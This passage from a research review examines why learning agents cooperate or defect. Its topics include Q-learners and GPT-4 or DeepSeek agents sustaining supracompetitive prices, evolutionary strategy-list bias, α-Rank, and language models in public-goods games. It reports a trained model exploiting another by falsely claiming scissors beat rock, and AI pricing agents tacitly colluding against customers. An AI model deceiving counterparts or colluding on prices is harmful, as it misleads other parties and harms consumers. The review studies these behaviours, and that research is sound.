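Slow adaptation does not guarantee an advantage, however. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, in Trust-and-Split. The Qwen model learned to exploit the larger one, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. A fixed policy helps an agent only if it makes cooperation the other agent's best response.

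## Why do some simple learners cooperate where the models predict defection?

The replicator equation predicts defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and most of the naive learners in the previous section ended up defecting. Q-learners are naive learners too, but pairs of them often cooperate for most of a long run. Economists have studied this mainly in simulated markets, where cooperating means keeping prices high at customers' expense. The cause of the cooperation matters because some kinds would end as soon as one side changed its algorithm.

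### Q-learners that set prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which Q-learners set the prices. In the basic version, two sellers choose their prices at the same time in every period. Each product costs 1 to make, and a seller that undercuts its rival wins some of the rival's customers. Two sellers that cared only about current profit would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

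Each learner's only information about the market was the previous period's prices. It chose prices at random at first and explored less over time. Each setting had 1,000 sessions, and each session continued until behaviour stabilised, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. Prices ended up somewhat below the monopoly level but far above the competitive one.

Economists measure such results by the profit gain,

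(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. In Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), *Algorithmic collusion*, the same researchers used a market with identical products. Learners that gave enough weight to future profit earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit, which is a profit gain of nearly 0.8 or more.

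Memory makes such prices possible because it allows sellers to punish each other. Suppose both sellers in the first market charge 1.80 and earn 0.33 each per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.61 earns 0.36 for one period. If its rival then charges 1.47 from the next period on, the seller can earn at most 0.22 per period. Undercutting is then worthwhile only if the seller's discount factor, the weight it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, is below about 0.26. In the 2020 simulations, learners responded to a price cut by charging low prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to the old level.

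### Punishment or poor exploration?

Many economists use the word "collusion" only if threats of punishment keep prices high. In 2022, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices among Q-learners that couldn't make such threats, because they had no memory or maximized only current profit. Q-learners may therefore charge high prices simply because they fail to learn that undercutting pays.

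Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that the result depended on how the learners explored. Asker and colleagues had set the initial estimates of what each price would earn far too high. Such a learner tries a price, earns less than it estimated, tries another, and stops exploring once its estimates match what it has been earning. Calvano and colleagues compared this method with random exploration in a market where the unit cost was 1 and customers would pay up to 2. Without memory, random explorers almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while learners with inflated estimates settled much higher. With memory, random explorers charged high prices only if they gave enough weight to future profit.

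These comparisons support the view that the learners in the 2020 study relied on punishment. If poor exploration alone had kept prices high, removing memory or concern for the future should not have lowered them. But the question is not settled. Lambin argues that the apparent punishments are also spurious, and that high prices result from both sides learning at once. Epivent and Lambin found that the algorithms also punish a rival for raising its price. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this is puzzling, but point out that some textbook collusive strategies do the same.

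Tests for punishment can also miss high prices that have another cause. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers have a positive probability of locking in prices above the competitive level without communicating or punishing each other.

### How stale estimates sustain cooperation

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains step by step how learners without memory can cooperate. In its prisoner's dilemma, two agents have 2 dollars each and decide whether to put the money into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2, then divided equally between them. With g = 1.8, the agents earn 3.6 each if both contribute and 2 each if neither does. If only one contributes, it earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8. An agent therefore earns 0.2 more by defecting, that is, by keeping its money, whatever the other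 does.

Each Q-learner takes the action with the higher estimate 90 per cent of the time and chooses at random otherwise, so it takes the other one in 5 per cent of rounds. It updates only the estimate for the action it took, as Q-learners normally do. The example below uses a learning rate of 0.05, as in the study's simulations, but leaves out future rewards to keep the numbers simple.

| Round | Agent 1: cooperate | Agent 1: defect | Agent 2: cooperate | Agent 2: defect |
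|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.50 | 3.49 | 3.52 | 3.46 |
| 1: agent 1 defects at random, agent 2 cooperates | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.43 | 3.46 |
| 2: both defect | 3.50 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 |

In round 1, agent 1 earns 3.8 and now rates defection higher than cooperation. Agent 2 earns only 1.8, so it also rates defection higher. In round 2, both defect and earn 2, which lowers their estimates for defection. Both then rate cooperation higher again and return to it.

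Agent 1's estimate for cooperating stays at 3.50 because it never cooperates while agent 2 is defecting. Cooperating in round 2 would have earned it only 1.8. Agent 1 therefore compares the payoff from mutual cooperation with the payoff from mutual defection, which makes cooperation look better. When the agents return to cooperation, their occasional random defections earn 3.8 and slowly raise their estimates for defecting, until the cycle repeats. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. Neither agent threatens the other or remembers what the other did.

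If both agents have the same estimates, their formula implies that cooperation is the preferred action about 99 per cent of the time for g = 1.8 and 86 per cent for g = 1.2, with exploration at 10 per cent. Cooperation of this kind is impossible if the exploration rate is above

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

which is 67 per cent for g = 1.8 and 18 per cent for g = 1.2. Below this threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza started their simulations with estimates above any achievable reward, and Calvano and colleagues point out that agents with neutral starting estimates learn to defect.

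The smooth limit of Q-learning does not predict this cooperation because all estimates change at the same speed in that limit. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms whose estimates change at the same speed learn to avoid dominated strategies. In frequency-adjusted Q-learning, estimates change at the same speed on average, so the correction that brings Q-learning closer to the replicator equation also removes the cause of the cooperation.

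### When random fluctuations help

Q-learners with memory can cooperate for a different reason. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied a close relative of Q-learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with agents that remember one round. Mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector earns 1.5 and a lone cooperator loses 0.2. When agents explore little, only three pairs of strategies are stable: both always defect, both play win-stay, lose-shift, or both play grim trigger, which here cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat is not stable. Grim trigger cooperates less reliably than win-stay, lose-shift because an exploratory defection usually leads to lasting mutual defection.

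With hardly any exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is stable if the discount factor is above 0.5. An agent that defects against it gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 in the round of mutual defection that follows. Exploration makes the future less predictable, so the agents have to give it more weight. The condition found by Barfuss and Meylahn gives these minimum values:

| Exploration rate | Minimum discount factor |
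|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.93 |

Above an exploration rate of about 33 per cent, win-stay, lose-shift is never stable with these payoffs.

Agents may not learn win-stay, lose-shift even when it is stable. Barfuss and Meylahn first removed all randomness from the updates, so that agents learned from exact averages. They tried 250 random sets of starting estimates with a discount factor of 0.99. At most 40 to 50 per cent of these led to win-stay, lose-shift, and this required learning and exploration rates below about 0.1. When either rate was higher, more than half led to constant defection.

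They then restored the randomness by letting agents learn from finite batches of rounds. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.3, the share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80 per cent. The learning rate was three times the limit for the smooth version, so an analysis without randomness would have predicted mostly defection.

Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random errors dislodge agents from defection more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. For example, if a pair has a 1 per cent chance per update of moving from defection to win-stay, lose-shift and a 0.1 per cent chance of moving back, it will spend about 91 per cent of its time in win-stay, lose-shift. The simulations fit this explanation, but it has not yet been proved. However, according to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), Bertrand and colleagues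 proved in 2025 that Q-learners that remember one round can converge to win-stay, lose-shift.

Cooperation also takes a long time to appear. Learners that updated after every round needed about a million rounds, and those that learned from batches needed about 100,000. A researcher who stopped earlier could wrongly conclude that the agents never cooperate.

### A folk theorem for learning agents

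The replicator equation allows cooperation when the game is repeated. The classical folk theorem says that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could force it down to. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for agents that learn by Q-learning, ordinary gradient steps or the replicator equation.

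In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always secure 1 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers every achievable pair of average payoffs above 1, including 3 each from full cooperation and 1.1 each from occasional cooperation. Learners reach a chosen pair of payoffs, to within a small error and with probability as close to one as desired, under these conditions:

- They are patient enough and remember enough recent rounds.
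- They start close to an equilibrium that produces those payoffs, in which any agent that switched strategy would lose.
- Their learning steps are small enough and shrink over time.

Each agent's options in this theorem are complete plans for the repeated game. With two actions and one round of memory, a plan specifies an opening move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so there are 2⁵ = 32 plans. With two rounds of memory, there are about two million. A replicator equation for cooperation and defection alone would leave out every plan that can punish.

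Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that collusion is an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning, but this claim goes further than their theorem. Constant mutual defection also meets the theorem's condition for a stable equilibrium, so learners that start near it stay there too. The researchers leave for future work the question of how many starting points lead to cooperation, so their theorem doesn't conflict with the results on policy gradient learners, which had enough memory to reciprocate but usually ended up defecting.

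### Language models that set prices

Language-model agents reach high prices much faster than Q-learners. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market as the 2020 study, with 300 periods per run. Each agent received the history of the last 100 periods, its own notes and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars, or mention that the competitor was an AI.

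Across 42 runs, the agents charged more than the competitive price. How much more depended on details of the instructions. Repeating the importance of profit led to near-monopoly profits, while mentioning that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices and profits. The results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

To find out why, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices then rose substantially, which is good evidence that concern about price wars affects pricing. It is probably not the only cause, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. When a competitor cut its price, agents also lowered theirs on average for several periods, as they would if they were punishing the cut.

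The models' parameters did not change during these runs, so neither stale Q-learning estimates nor random fluctuations in training can explain the result. The agents could have acquired a habit of avoiding price wars from their training text, but Fish and colleagues do not establish where the habit came from.

### When one side changes

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether high prices survive when the two sellers differ. Most of their agents were a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and they ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods each time. The last column below gives the profit gain that their demand formula implies if both sellers charge the average price.

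| Pairing | Average price | Above competitive price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Patient models of different sizes | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |
| One patient model, one concerned only with current profit | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Only one model sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Patient model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58* | 8% | – |
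| Patient model and Q-learner with a fixed policy | 1.51* | 2% | – |

*Prices did not settle, so this is the average of the lowest final prices.

Differences between sellers reduce prices, but the percentages understate how robust high prices are. When one model sets its price based only on current profit, the price is just 10 per cent above the competitive level, but the sellers get about half the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

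Keppo and colleagues also tested five patient models, whose final prices were about 15 per cent above the competitive price for five sellers, which is about 1.31 under their demand formula. They report a gap of only 3 per cent because they used the competitive price for two sellers. The final prices had not settled and could have fallen further.

Cooperation based on stale estimates should be the least robust. It requires both agents to return to cooperation at nearly the same time because each is learning from the other. If one agent stops learning and always cooperates, the other will eventually discover that defection earns 3.8 instead of 3.6. If one agent switches to an algorithm that updates all its estimates equally fast, it will learn to defect, and the other will have no reason to keep cooperating.

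Win-stay, lose-shift has a better chance of surviving. With the payoffs used by Barfuss and Meylahn, an opponent that always defects against it alternates between earning 1.5 and 0, for an average of 0.75 per round, while one that cooperates earns 1 per round. A patient new learner therefore earns more by cooperating, provided the other agent keeps its strategy and the new learner explores long enough to discover the difference. If both agents retrain from scratch, they may end up defecting.

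*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports an experiment in which Q-learners that set prices stopped colluding when researchers moved their policies from the training environment to the market. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), high prices are vulnerable to this change whether or not the algorithms learned to punish defection. Agents trained separately may therefore not cooperate with each other, even if each cooperated with its training partner. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

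Fixed algorithms can make a market more competitive, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that they can also raise prices, even if they contain no threats, because deploying one commits the seller to a way of responding.

Evidence from real markets fits the idea that both sides need suitable algorithms. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. But Calvano and colleagues note that such studies usually cannot identify the mechanism, so the petrol data do not show whether the algorithms punished price cuts or failed to discover that undercutting was profitable.

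## How much depends on the strategies and payoffs the modeller writes down?

Most evolutionary models include only two to four strategies. A network searches a far larger space of strategies during training, because it learns what to do in every situation it meets, and its actions can change which situations come next. Changing which strategies a model includes can reverse its conclusion even if its equation stays the same.

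### One added strategy

In an example repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players get a payoff of 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Strategy | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
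| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always defect | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |

If the list contains only "always cooperate" and "always defect", defectors earn 1 more than cooperators against either opponent, so defection takes over.

Suppose the modeller adds tit-for-tat, leaves the payoffs between the two original strategies unchanged, and starts with a third of the population playing each strategy. Cooperators then earn 2 on average, tit-for-tat players 2.3 and defectors 2.1, while the population average is 2.13. Defectors therefore decline, slowly at first and then faster as tit-for-tat players replace the unconditional cooperators they exploit. Eventually the defectors die out, leaving a mixture of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators who all cooperate.

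The new result does not always hold. If tit-for-tat starts out rare enough, defection still wins. Once the defectors have gone, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn the same, so in a finite population their shares drift at random. If tit-for-tat falls below about 37 per cent, a new defector earns more than everyone else and defection can spread again.

### What the short lists leave out

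García and Traulsen (2025) use this game in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* to argue that evolutionary theorists often choose strategies in a way that favours cooperation. Each of the three strategies above can be written as an opening move plus a reply to each of the opponent's two possible last moves. There are eight such strategies, and the usual list omits five. A strategy playing against itself cooperates half the time on average across all eight, but two thirds of the time across the usual three, so the usual list favours cooperation even before selection acts.

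In simulations of 20 agents, cooperation still evolved when all eight strategies were included, but there was less of it. Some strategies that modellers would normally leave out became common. One of them, which cooperates once and then always defects, could be about as common as constant defection.

The list matters much more in their second example, a public goods game with optional punishment. Players can contribute to the pool, free-ride, or stay out for a small guaranteed income as "loners". The standard model has four strategies: contributors, contributors who also pay to punish free-riders, free-riders, and loners. Punishers become the most common type, and cooperation is high. But this list leaves out free-riders who punish contributors, which people sometimes do in experiments. If players can choose whether to punish each of the three types (contributors, free-riders and loners),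 there are 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies, and cooperation collapses.

García and Traulsen trace the collapse to the assumption that loners can punish and be punished. If neither is possible, nine strategies remain and the original result returns. Whether punishment supports cooperation in this model therefore depends on whether players can punish someone who never joined the game. In a group hunt, the answer might depend on whether those who stay at home can see who contributed.

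Their third example concerns reputation. Cooperation is high when agents choose only how to treat people with good and bad reputations, and everyone judges reputations by the same strict rule. If each agent can also adopt any of 16 rules for judging others, the number of strategies rises from four to 64 and cooperation collapses. Agents who behave the same way earn the same payoffs whatever rule they use to judge others, so the rules drift.

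García and Traulsen recommend that modellers include every strategy of the same complexity, state exactly who can do what to whom, and check the assumptions against observed behaviour. Instead of using a fixed list, modellers can keep drawing new strategies at random from a whole space, as *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* does with memory-one strategies.

AI researchers, by contrast, usually specify what agents can observe and do, then let training find the policies. García and Traulsen expect this to produce a less biased set of strategies, though they note that the results also depend on training settings that have little to do with the game. Training is also biased towards policies that are easy to learn.

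### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a payoff table, cooperating and defecting are equally easy because each is a single action. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied games in which agents had to learn how to cooperate and how to defect by combining basic movements. Such a game is a *sequential social dilemma* if whole policies, rather than single actions, have the payoffs of a social dilemma.

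In the game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target for a while, leaving all the apples to the agent that fired. Firing brings no direct reward. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture is worth more to each wolf if both are nearby.

To compare these games with classical ones, Leibo and colleagues estimated payoff tables from trained policies:

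1. They trained agents under conditions that led to different behaviour. In Gathering, agents that trained with plentiful apples seldom fired, while agents that trained with scarce apples fired often.
2. They labelled the peaceful policies "cooperate" and the aggressive ones "defect".
3. They paired the policies in the same environment and averaged the rewards to fill in the four entries of a table.

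The tables for the two games included versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and hawk-dove, but they did not explain the effect of network size. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that defection is the harder behaviour to learn in Gathering, because an agent has to aim at a moving opponent, while cooperation is the harder one in Wolfpack, because a wolf has to coordinate with its partner. This explanation fits the results, but network size can also affect training in other ways.

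Labelling policies as cooperative or defecting also causes problems, because more cooperation does not always mean higher rewards, as Barfuss (2024) points out in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*. Suppose two agents each get 3 when both cooperate, but when only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 0. If they take turns defecting, they average 3.5 each per round, more than if they always cooperated.

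Barfuss's other example adds a third action to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player can ignore the dilemma and collect a pot of gold worth more than any payoff in it. Both should take the gold, so their interests don't conflict. But a researcher who measured only one cooperative and one defecting policy would still report a social dilemma.

Later environments contained important strategies that a table of "cooperate" and "defect" would have left out. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), apples grew back faster when other apples remained nearby. Agents first learned to overharvest. Later they became so good at temporarily removing one another with a beam that fewer were harvesting at any time, and the apples recovered because of this exclusion rather than restraint.

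In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave some agents an aversion to unequal rewards. In a game where someone had to clean a river before apples could grow, agents cooperated better if they disliked earning more than others. In a harvesting game, they cooperated better if they disliked earning less, because they then punished overharvesters. The same change in motivation can therefore improve cooperation in one social dilemma but not in another.

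### Train first, then measure the payoffs

Empirical game-theoretic analysis still uses a payoff table, but the payoffs come from games between trained agents. Researchers train the agents, have them play each other many times, and average the results. They then apply an evolutionary model to the table. Each "strategy" is a complete agent, such as one version of the Go program AlphaGo, so nobody has to decide which policies count as cooperative.

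The replicator equation is easy to interpret for three or four agents, but researchers can't plot its paths for more. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with a model of finite populations that can rank many more agents. In the simplest case, there is one population, and almost all the time its members all use the same agent. Occasionally a different agent appears and either takes over or dies out. α-Rank calculates the probability of each possible takeover, called the fixation probability, then ranks the agents by the share of time the population would spend using each one in the long run.

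α-Rank can handle cyclic results. Suppose agent A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so no ordering from best to worst fits. Under strong selection, C replaces A, B replaces C and A replaces B in its model, so the population spends a third of its time with each. An agent that loses to all three gets a score close to zero.

But the scores depend on which agents are on the list. Suppose a researcher adds an exact copy of B. Two agents can now replace C, so the population leaves C twice as fast. A's score rises to 40 per cent, while C and the two copies of B get 20 per cent each. A now ranks first, although A itself hasn't changed. Under the replicator equation, the two copies would split B's long-run average of one third, and A and C would keep theirs. A developer who enters several nearly identical versions of an agent could therefore change the α-Rank order of the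 others.

Sampling error can also make cycles appear in the measured results when none exist. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 52 per cent of games. If each pair plays 101 games, the worse agent wins the majority about 34 per cent of the time, and the three results form a cycle about 23 per cent of the time. Strong selection makes this worse because it turns even a small measured advantage into an almost certain takeover. Measuring one win rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 2,400 games. For 100 agents, which form 4,950 pairs, that is nearly 12 million games.

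Playing more games does not make up for missing strategies. An agent can rank first among those tested and still lose to one that nobody trained. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* reduces this risk by training a new agent against a mixture of the existing ones, adding it to the payoff table and repeating. Because this method finds new strategies through training, it can still miss a strong one that is hard to learn.

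Omidshafiei and colleagues propose α-Rank as a way to evaluate agents, and its imagined population is useful for that purpose even if no real population behaves like it.

### When actions change the environment

The other fix is to extend the learning equation instead of reducing the game to one table. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) argue for equations in which agents' actions change the state of their environment. These equations are still simple enough for researchers to map where learning leads from every starting policy. Doing the same with ordinary training would take a huge number of runs.

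Each agent has a separate policy for each state. In the version for actor-critic learning, a common kind of reinforcement learning, the probability of action a in state s changes by the rule

new x(s, a) is proportional to old x(s, a) × exp(η Q(s, a))

where η is the step size and Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the action, including the discounted value of the states that follow, given everyone's current policies. This is the Hedge update with long-run value in place of immediate payoff. The rule averages out all randomness, as if agents collected unlimited experience between updates.

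In an example from Barfuss's supplement, two agents share an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, they each earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator loses 2. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse at that step. Each agent loses 5 on the step when the environment collapses and on every step that it stays degraded. A degraded environment has a 1 per cent chance of recovering at each step, whatever the agents do.

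The payoffs in the prosperous state form a prisoner's dilemma, so an ordinary payoff table would predict defection. With a discount factor of 0.75, however, the choice is different:

- **If the other agent always cooperates**, defecting once gains 1.2 immediately, after allowing for the chance of collapse at that step. But the extra 10 per cent risk of being in the degraded state afterwards costs about 1.75, so cooperating is better.
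- **If the other agent always defects**, cooperating once costs 1.3 immediately and saves only about 0.74 later, so defecting is better.

Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore stable, as in a stag hunt. The same calculation shows that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when the discount factor is above about 0.67, and mutual defection when it is below about 0.91. Barfuss and colleagues followed the equation from 250 random starting policies at each discount factor. All 250 led to defection when the discount factor was below about 0.7, and to cooperation when it was above about 0.85. Between 0.85 and 0.91, mutual defection is still stable, but so few starting policies lead to it that the sample apparently contained none.

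One could try to repair the payoff table by entering long-run payoffs. For agents that start in the prosperous state and never change their policies, these are as follows, scaled to an average per step:

| Policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | −2.91 |
| Always defect | 0.58 | −2.47 |

This table correctly identifies the game as a stag hunt but puts the tipping point too low. According to the table, two agents with the same starting policy learn to cooperate if they begin above 51 per cent cooperation. In the learning equation the threshold is about 61 per cent, so two agents that start at 55 per cent end up defecting. The error comes from treating a partner that cooperates 55 per cent of the time as a 55 per cent chance of meeting a constant cooperator. A partner that mixes its actions will eventually cause a collapse, which affects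 every later step.

The agents' history can also affect what they do. In another simulation, Barfuss and colleagues slowly changed the discount factor while agents kept learning and exploring. As it rose, the agents defected until it reached about 0.83, then suddenly switched to cooperation. As it fell again, they kept cooperating until it was down to about 0.7. A developer who observed such agents at 0.75 could therefore see either defection or cooperation, even with identical rewards and settings.

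*Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* (2024) develops the idea into a more general theory. It shows that the risk of environmental collapse can create incentives to cooperate even if agents have no direct social interactions.

Barfuss and colleagues think it highly likely that large learning systems also have sudden transitions and depend on their history in this way, but they have not shown it. Their example has only two agents and two states. Averaging out randomness can also change the result, since random errors in learning helped Q-learners reach cooperation in Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations. As a compromise, a modeller could reduce a detailed environment to a few important states instead of one payoff table. In Barfuss's example, two agents wander across a coloured grid and play different games depending on where they meet. Three states might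 describe this environment well enough, but nobody knows how much a further reduction to one payoff table would lose.

### The case for simple models

Defenders of short lists can answer that the cause of a result is easier to find in a model with fewer parts. García and Traulsen want modellers to check results from three-strategy models against a fuller list, but they don't object to such models in themselves. They could identify the decisive assumption in the punishment game because the model made so few assumptions. A collapse of cooperation among large networks would be harder to explain, because the cause could be the rewards, the network size, the learning rate or an accident of one training run.

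Barfuss and colleagues make the same complaint about detailed simulations, which take a lot of computation, vary from run to run and have many adjustable settings. For example, simulations showed the effect of network size in Gathering and Wolfpack but did not establish its cause.

Simple models can also make accurate predictions about complicated animals. García and Traulsen compare harvesting games with an old foraging model that ignores how animals move and assumes they are all alike. The model predicts that animals will spread out across feeding sites until each gets an equal share of the food. Long-term observations of wild fish and controlled experiments both confirmed this prediction. The comparison is encouraging for models of harvesting agents, but it does not show that agents will learn to spread out, particularly if they can drive each other away.

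García and Traulsen go further and expect mechanisms that align individual and group incentives to work regardless of how agents learn. This is plausible when a mechanism gives each agent a higher payoff for cooperating, whatever the others do. It is too optimistic when cooperation is one of several stable outcomes, as in the environment that can collapse, or when cooperation depends on agents copying successful neighbours. In those cases, a simple model can show that cooperation is possible, but researchers still have to train the agents to find out whether they will cooperate.

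## Do language-model agents respond to payoffs as the models assume?

A deployed language model differs from the players that evolutionary models assume. Its rewards don't change its parameters during play, so it can adapt only through the text it receives. It also has tendencies from training that may be unrelated to the game. Multi-agent training can replace these tendencies with greedy play, but a deployed language model ordinarily gets no such training between rounds.

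Both readings of the replicator equation assume that behaviour follows payoffs, either within each agent or across the population. Researchers can test the within-agent assumption directly by changing the payoffs of a game and checking whether a language model plays differently.

### Paying to prevent a disaster

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on five models in 3,950 games. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they did not contribute. Otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

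A fair share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If every player contributes that much, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes anything, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. A group therefore earns most by contributing nothing when p is below one half, and by reaching exactly 120 when p is above one half. When p is zero, there is no disaster to prevent, so every contribution is wasted.

The table shows the average contribution per player when six copies of one model played together. For the last three columns, the researchers used neutral wording and told each model that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

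| Model | Usual prompt, no risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Goal stated, no risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
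| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the usual prompt, every model except Grok contributed about a fair share at every positive risk level, and Grok contributed far more. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed at zero risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

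A very cautious player might give up 20 units to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so contributing at low risk is not necessarily a mistake. Caution can't explain contributing at zero risk, though, and neither can generosity, because the money helps nobody. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which language models kept contributing to a public good that returned nothing.

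Such a habit can look like skilled cooperation. Gemini players contributed exactly 2 in every round 99.7 per cent of the time, which was the best a group could do at high risk. At 10 per cent risk, contributing 2 every round left each player with 20 units instead of an average of 36. Qwen players usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and then nothing, so their groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games.

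Huynh and colleagues chose one model per company, each of which a developer might plausibly use to run many agents. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite are cheap versions within their families, and Qwen and Grok ran without a reasoning mode. Stronger models may behave differently. Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games and found that the reasoning models cooperated less and punished less.

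### Instructions and wording

In the usual prompt, Huynh and colleagues called the pool a "climate account", wrote that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at equal shares. Removing the hint did not significantly lower any model's contributions, and it raised Qwen's from about 18 to 35. Without the moral language, most models still contributed when the risk was zero.

Stating the goal had a much larger effect. Claude Haiku and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk, and Qwen contributed far less than before. The usual prompt stated no goal, so some of the apparent indifference to payoffs may have been uncertainty about what to maximise. But even with a stated goal, Claude Haiku and Gemini contributed as much at 10 per cent risk as at 90 per cent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution to a fair share as the risk rose. The researchers tried only one phrasing of the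 goal.

Instructions also decided the outcome in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), by Yao, Chen and Zhang. In one game, Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. In the other, a Cournot game, each agent chose how much to produce, and profit per unit fell as total output rose. In the two-player version, each agent produces 5 units and earns 25 at the Nash equilibrium, but each would earn about 28 if both produced 3.75.

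Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit played best responses and settled at the Nash equilibrium. With a goal covering many rounds and a cooperative prompt, two agents in the Cournot game each cut output to 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one agent's opponent expand output, the agent retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut back. Cooperation broke down as the game ended.

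Yao and colleagues showed that language-model agents can carry out a reciprocal strategy when the prompt describes it. In the prompt for the resource game, they explained why everyone gains from lower bids and instructed the agents to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish exploitation. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that language-model agents tend to cooperate when they have the opportunity. The paper also shows only a few runs.

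One result in the same study is hard to reconcile with payoff-driven play. In games with more than two agents, cooperation failed and play became erratic when agents saw only the total of everyone's actions, even though an agent's payoff depends on the others' actions only through that total.

Rewording a game can change how language models play it, even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) presented GPT-4 with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between friends. GPT-4 cooperated, and its stated reason was that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. In evolutionary models, having no future rounds favors defection. The language used can also matter. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), some GPT-4o players cooperated more in French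 than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese.

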